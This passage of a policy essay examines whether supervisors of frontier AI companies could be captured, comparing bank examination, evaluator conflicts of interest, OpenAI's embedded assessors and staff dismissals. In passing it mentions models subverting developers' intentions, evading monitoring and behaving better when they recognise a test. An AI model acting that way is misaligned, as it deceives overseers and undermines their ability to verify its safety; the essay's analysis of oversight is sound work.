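
Bennett's proposal and the one by Nguyen and colleagues would both have supervisors look at how a company manages risk as well as at individual test results. Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank also looked at risk management, and they wrote many findings about plans and controls while the bank's bonds lost value. As a safeguard, Bennett proposes that supervisors check some things themselves, for example by repeating a safety test with a surprising result.

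Koonin (2026) is more sceptical, arguing in *Regulating AI Development* that governments can regulate how people use AI in their own countries, but that structural constraints weaken traditional regulation of development at the global frontier. National borders are an obvious difficulty, since supervisors in San Francisco would learn nothing about how a Chinese laboratory trains its models. Thomas would bar American cloud companies from offering a foreign model until the new body had certified it, but accepts that a determined user would still reach it.

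## Whether supervisors of AI companies would be captured

Wills wants governments to supervise AI developers but concedes that supervisors can become too deferential to an industry, especially one that pays much more than the government does. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know far more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources. It treats AI as a prime example.

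### The argument from banking

Bank examiners have wide discretion, work in secret, meet the same managers day after day, rely on the bank for information and could earn more by joining it. The usual argument is that these conditions make examiners lenient. Supervisors of AI companies would work under the same conditions, so by this argument they would become lenient too.

The description of bank examiners is fair, at least at the largest banks, but it is much harder to show that the conditions it describes cause leniency. The best evidence concerns discretion. State and federal examiners differed most over the Management grade, but the banks' influence doesn't clearly explain that difference. Nobody has measured whether daily contact changes an examiner's grades. Secrecy hides leniency but doesn't by itself give an examiner a reason to be lenient. The evidence from banking therefore justifies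 warning that supervisors of AI companies could be captured, but not confidently predicting that they will be.

Capture may also be easier to guard against in banking than in AI, because AI supervisors would start without three advantages that bank supervision has. Bank examiners can rely on capital rules when a bank disputes their judgement. The FDIC's insurance fund loses money when a bank fails, which gives at least one agency a reason to be strict. Researchers can compare old ratings with hundreds of bank failures.

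| Condition | Large banks | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion | Wide, but backed by capital and liquidity rules | Wider, with no agreed measure of safety |
| Secrecy | The law bars banks from publishing their ratings | Undecided; outside evaluators already publish some conclusions |
| Daily contact | Common, with unmeasured effects | Likely, partly because secure work has to happen on site |
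| Information | Examiners can check much of it against loan files and market prices | Mostly comes from the company's own models, tests and computers |
| Better-paid jobs | At thousands of banks | At perhaps six companies, for several times a government salary |

There is little direct evidence about AI because there are hardly any AI supervisors to study. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in early 2024 with policy experts, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about the industry's influence. Their most common concern, raised in 15 interviews, was that companies were deciding which problems officials discuss. Most of the experts feared that rules would be too weak or that there would be none. The United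 States was not yet enforcing any rules for general-purpose models, so the interviewees could only guess how supervisors would behave.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. According to the University of Edinburgh's summary, *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, they searched news articles about major AI events and identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, some familiar from the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles are good evidence that companies try to influence policy, but weaker evidence that officials would otherwise have decided differently, which Carpenter and Moss's test requires.

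### Pay and the next job

The ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, while Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million. A supervisor on $200,000 who expected to spend ten years at an AI company would gain $8 million by moving there, before counting any rise in the value of its shares. Waiting a year before moving would reduce the gain to $7.2 million. For a bank examiner who stood to gain $100,000 a year, the same wait would reduce the ten-year gain from $1 million to $900,000.

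A longer wait would deter more people from seeking such a job, but AI changes so quickly that much of a person's knowledge might be out of date after three years away from the field. Many good candidates would probably refuse to become supervisors on those terms.

If AI companies value expertise as banks seem to, supervisors could still improve their job prospects by being rigorous. But there are perhaps six top AI employers, compared with thousands of banks, so an AI supervisor who offends one company would put at risk a larger share of their options than a bank examiner would. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered in 2024. Some expected it to matter more once there were rules to enforce, and one pointed out that few credible experts on AI policy are both independent of the industry and unlikely to want a job in it later.

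A body funded by the industry could pay market salaries, which would give its staff much less reason to leave. Several proposals would copy FINRA, the brokers' organisation, which offers a partial test of whether such a body would discipline its most powerful members. *The Self-Regulation of Investment Bankers* (Tuch, 2015) examined FINRA's disciplinary record from January 2008 to June 2013. FINRA sanctioned 4,116 individuals, of whom 18 were investment bankers, and only ten of those 18 had mistreated clients. It also sanctioned 1,645 firms, 16 of them over their investment bankers.

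Judges in Delaware, where many merger disputes end up, had criticised several bankers by name or by firm for serious misconduct, but Tuch found no disciplinary action on those bankers' records. The low numbers therefore may not mean that investment bankers seldom broke the rules. Tuch considers whether FINRA was captured, lacked expertise in investment banking, had rules that were too general, or preferred to protect ordinary investors. FINRA may have changed since 2013, although FINRA (2026) still emphasises education and outreach to deal with risks before discipline becomes necessary.

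Thomas expects members of an AI body to want strict enforcement because each would like its rivals to face scrutiny. Investment banks also compete fiercely, but their rivalry led to few sanctions. An AI body would at least find it harder to appear active by punishing small firms, because it would have few members.

### A handful of companies

With only about six AI companies, the government could afford a large team for each, but it would have trouble rotating supervisors between companies. If each team had 21 people and each supervisor changed companies every five years, about 25 would move each year, taking detailed knowledge of one company's unreleased models to a rival. Bank examiners also carry secrets between competitors, but a bank's loan files are probably worth less to a rival than a new training method.

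Five-year postings may also be too long. A supervisor who started in December 2021 would have arrived before ChatGPT existed and would only now be due to leave. Shorter postings would limit friendships with company staff, but supervisors would more often have to learn how an unfamiliar company works.

A single team could examine the same issue at every company, which would make comparing them easier. But six companies are too few to establish what is normal. If all six monitored their models badly, bad monitoring would look like standard practice.

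### Relying on the company's tests

An examiner who doubts a bank's valuation of a loan can check the borrower's payments and have the mortgaged building appraised. A supervisor of an AI company who doubts a safety test result has to repeat the test on a model the company trained, usually on the company's computers and with its tools. Even a large team could read only a small part of what the models write, so company staff would often choose what the supervisors saw.

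Current laws provide much less access than that. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how laws and bills from 2025 treat models that a company uses only internally. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover "extensive" internal use without defining it. They require risk summaries but not the test data behind them, and neither provides for independent verification. The EU's rules require a new assessment when a model changes materially, but the company decides what counts as material. A proposed US federal law would let officials demand code and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to investigate.

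These gaps are also an argument for supervision, because the supervisors Wills proposes could demand the missing data. The main concern about capture is how hard it would be for outsiders to catch a lenient supervisor. Kwon and Casper point out that users, outside researchers, journalists and competitors can all find faults in a released model. A supervisor who had approved a dangerous one might be embarrassed within days. Outsiders can't test a model that stays inside the company, so a supervisor's leniency could go unnoticed for as long as a bank examiner's.

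### Judging safety without a capital ratio

A bank that falls below its minimum capital has to act, whatever its examiner thinks of its managers. AI has no equivalent number. Companies and evaluators instead use tests of dangerous abilities, records of incidents, and "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a given use. For example, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes four claims that Apollo Research will assess at OpenAI: that training did not reward a model for subverting its developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

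An evaluator can investigate such claims but has to judge how much evidence is enough. Suppose a model passes 1,000 independent tests without misbehaving. By a standard statistical rule, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, it would misbehave about 3,000 times a day if the company gave it a million similar tasks daily. The company could point out that the tests had found no failures, and the supervisor could reply that there had been too few tests. The disagreement would be worse if the model behaved better when it recognised a test.

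Whether a supervisor could stop a company from releasing a model would depend largely on who had the burden of proof. If the supervisor had to show that the model was dangerous, the company could release it when the evidence was unclear, and the supervisor could act as late as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did, even without being captured. Requiring the company to show that the model was safe would let the supervisor block the release in such cases, but might also delay harmless models.

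Who writes the tests also matters. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues compared debating technical details with AI companies to arguing with the military about its own statistics, because the other side knows the figures better and can always produce more. Some of the experts also thought that the safety policies companies have published would become the starting point for regulation. Thomas proposes lending company employees to the committees that draft the rules, to keep those committees up to date. This would bring in expertise but also let companies influence the standard by which supervisors judge them.

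Every grade for an AI company would therefore resemble the Management grade in CAMELS, on which examiners differ most.

### A small professional world

AI safety researchers move easily between companies, evaluators and government. Before joining OpenAI, Tomek Korbak worked at Anthropic, Jasmine Wang led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni helped found Apollo Research, which now has its own team at OpenAI. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that conflict-of-interest rules have not kept up with these moves. A standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum covers whether staff work for the company or a competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not recent jobs or pending offers. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

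Bak-Coleman reports that a member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR was assessing the company. The team correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own list of disclosures, so METR appears to have volunteered the information. Nobody has shown that the job talks changed the assessment, but a bank examiner in the same position would be a standard example of the revolving door. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for evaluators working inside the company.

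The organisations also have financial ties. In 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models and is now an assessor at OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator might be too harsh if it is partly owned by a competitor, or too lenient if it hopes to be bought by the company it assesses.

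It is less clear whether this shared background would make people lenient. Kwak's theory predicts that officials will favour people they consider their own kind, but an evaluator may identify with a company's safety researchers rather than its executives. None of the experts in the 2024 interviews suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry, although seven were concerned about deference to technical expertise and social status. Evaluators and employees who are friends can also share warnings that would never appear in a formal report. Korbak, Wang and Balesni had moved between several of these organisations, and all three later pressed OpenAI to give outsiders more access.

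### Political pressure

Thomas expects any supervising agency's attitude to follow the party in power, now that presidents can dismiss agency heads more easily. The 2024 interviewees said companies often told officials that regulation would make America lose its race with China, and an administration that believed this might tell supervisors to approve models quickly. Another administration might delay models after an alarming incident, or to punish a company it disliked.

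*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that, besides the AI industry, teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and other groups whose livelihoods AI threatens could try to sway a central regulator. These groups might ask for stricter rules than safety requires. The paper also notes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, and only three of the 17 interviews in 2024 touched on using AI policy to affect competition.

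A supervisor who approves a risky model on a president's orders may be following a bad policy, but this is capture only if the company brought the policy about. Limits on job offers wouldn't prevent such an approval. Requiring the orders to be in writing might help, because it would at least show who made the decision.

### What secrecy would protect

AI companies have no depositors who might run, so the case for keeping findings about them secret depends on trade secrets, security and candour.

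Trade secrets and security justify withholding details. A report can tell the public that a model can help with a cyberattack without explaining how, or that AI is speeding up a company's research without describing the method. Many of these details also lose their value faster than a bank's secrets, so a delay of a year or two might protect most of them, though instructions for making a weapon would need protection for much longer. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix faults before evaluators publish them. That is a reason for a temporary delay, and a fixed limit would stop a company from delaying publication indefinitely.

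A better reason for keeping a supervisor's conclusions private is that confidentiality encourages candour. An employee may tell a supervisor that a monitoring system worries them, but not if the remark will be in the news. The supervisor could keep such conversations confidential and still publish an overall judgement. If publication encouraged the company to hide problems, the supervisor would have to detect and punish that.

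Evaluators now working at OpenAI can publish much more than an examiner who finds a fault at a bank. Transluce, a non-profit research group, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will report which information it asked for and whether OpenAI provided it. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential material, but Transluce can tell readers if the removals affected its conclusions. Apollo has similar terms, and OpenAI can't ask it to remove a finding simply because the finding is unfavourable.

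However, Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, but the government will not automatically receive it. Trade secrets and security seem unlikely to justify hiding every result about those models, including a general conclusion about whether OpenAI's safety tests work on them.

### The OpenAI dismissals

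Supervisors also need employees who will tell them what the company hasn't. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job.

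The three gave a longer account in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, accidentally opened a sensitive message and, by her account, reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press.

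Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because they have seen neither the policies nor the messages. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling its secrets, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while trying to help an evaluator. Only Korbak's case directly concerned METR, so the episode doesn't show that OpenAI generally punishes people for talking to evaluators. But even a justified dismissal can frighten other employees if they don't know which rule their colleague broke. The letter asks OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

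The following month OpenAI announced its programme of embedded assessors. OpenAI has approved certain employees in advance to talk to Apollo, and if anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Under another term, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These rules might prevent an evaluator from publishing gossip as fact, but the company would also learn who had been talking.

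A law could let AI supervisors question any employee, as bank examiners can, and could protect employees who speak to them. Kwon and Casper note that SB 53 protects some whistleblowers but that New York's law does not. Protections for AI employees should cover warnings about dangers even when no rule has been broken. Otherwise, employees' claims might fail as Carmen Segarra's did. A court dismissed hers partly because the guidance she cited wasn't legally binding.

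### Outside evaluators as a check

Outside evaluators could make it harder for a government supervisor to be lenient, because the supervisor would have to explain why it approved a model despite any warning the evaluators had published. The evaluators would need enough access to find the problem themselves. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but the evaluator Transluce says its own access is not comparable. It has six weeks, and OpenAI must approve its staff and can refuse its requests for more information.

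In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four assessors could read employees' internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees.

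An evaluator who depends on a company for access has a reason to please the company even if it doesn't pay them. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but it hopes to return in early 2027 for a broader assessment. Bak-Coleman argues that the prospect of future access can influence a current evaluation. Bank examiners don't have this problem, because a bank can't refuse to let them back in. A legal right of access would protect evaluators better than more detailed disclosure forms would.

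Several evaluators help most if they check the same thing. OpenAI has given its four assessors somewhat different subjects, so one might not notice what another had missed. Joint examination by two agencies seems to have made bank supervision stricter, but either agency could act on what it found, while none of OpenAI's assessors can order a change.

### Which bank safeguards would work

| Bank safeguard | Use at AI companies | Main difficulty |
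|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Limited | Few companies, and supervisors would carry secrets to rivals |
| One-year cooling-off period | Weak | Leaves most of a very large pay rise |
| Rechecking the work of supervisors who leave | Good | Someone has to track where they go |
| Working off site | Limited | The most sensitive models should stay on company premises |
| Comparing companies | Good | All of them may share the same fault |
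| Two agencies with overlapping powers | Good | Each needs scarce experts |
| Written dissent | Good | Dissenters may harm their careers |
| Review after a failure | Limited | Few failures, and one might be catastrophic |
| Anonymous statistics | Poor | Readers could often guess which of six companies a figure described |

The safeguards that transfer best from banking to AI produce a second opinion and a written record. Those that rely on keeping supervisors at a distance from the companies transfer less well, because there are so few AI companies and the work is so sensitive. Supervision can be reviewed after lesser incidents, without waiting for a catastrophe. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that outsiders can study such an incident in detail, and an inspector could then also examine what the supervisors had known.

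### Early signs of capture

An inspector could look for signs of capture long before a disaster. These include the share of information requests that a company refuses, how often supervisors accept the refusals, and how long known faults remain unresolved. An inspector could also compare draft findings with final ones and count how many became milder after the company commented. If supervisors repeatedly found a model safe when independent evaluators did not, a third team could repeat the tests without knowing either result.

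Supervisors should look closely at changes to a test made just before a release. Silicon Valley Bank altered its models after they showed too much risk, and an AI company could raise the score at which it considers a model dangerous. Supervisors should record the original threshold, the reason for the change, and whether the model would have failed under the original threshold.

All of these signs can have innocent explanations. A fault may stay open because it is hard to fix, and a finding may become milder because the company has corrected a mistake. To tell these cases from capture, the inspector would need to know who asked for each change and what reasons they gave. The published evidence about Segarra's dispute at the New York Fed doesn't show whether anyone at Goldman asked for a softer finding. A log of such requests, kept from a supervisor's first day at an AI company, would let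 an inspector check who made them and what reasons they gave.
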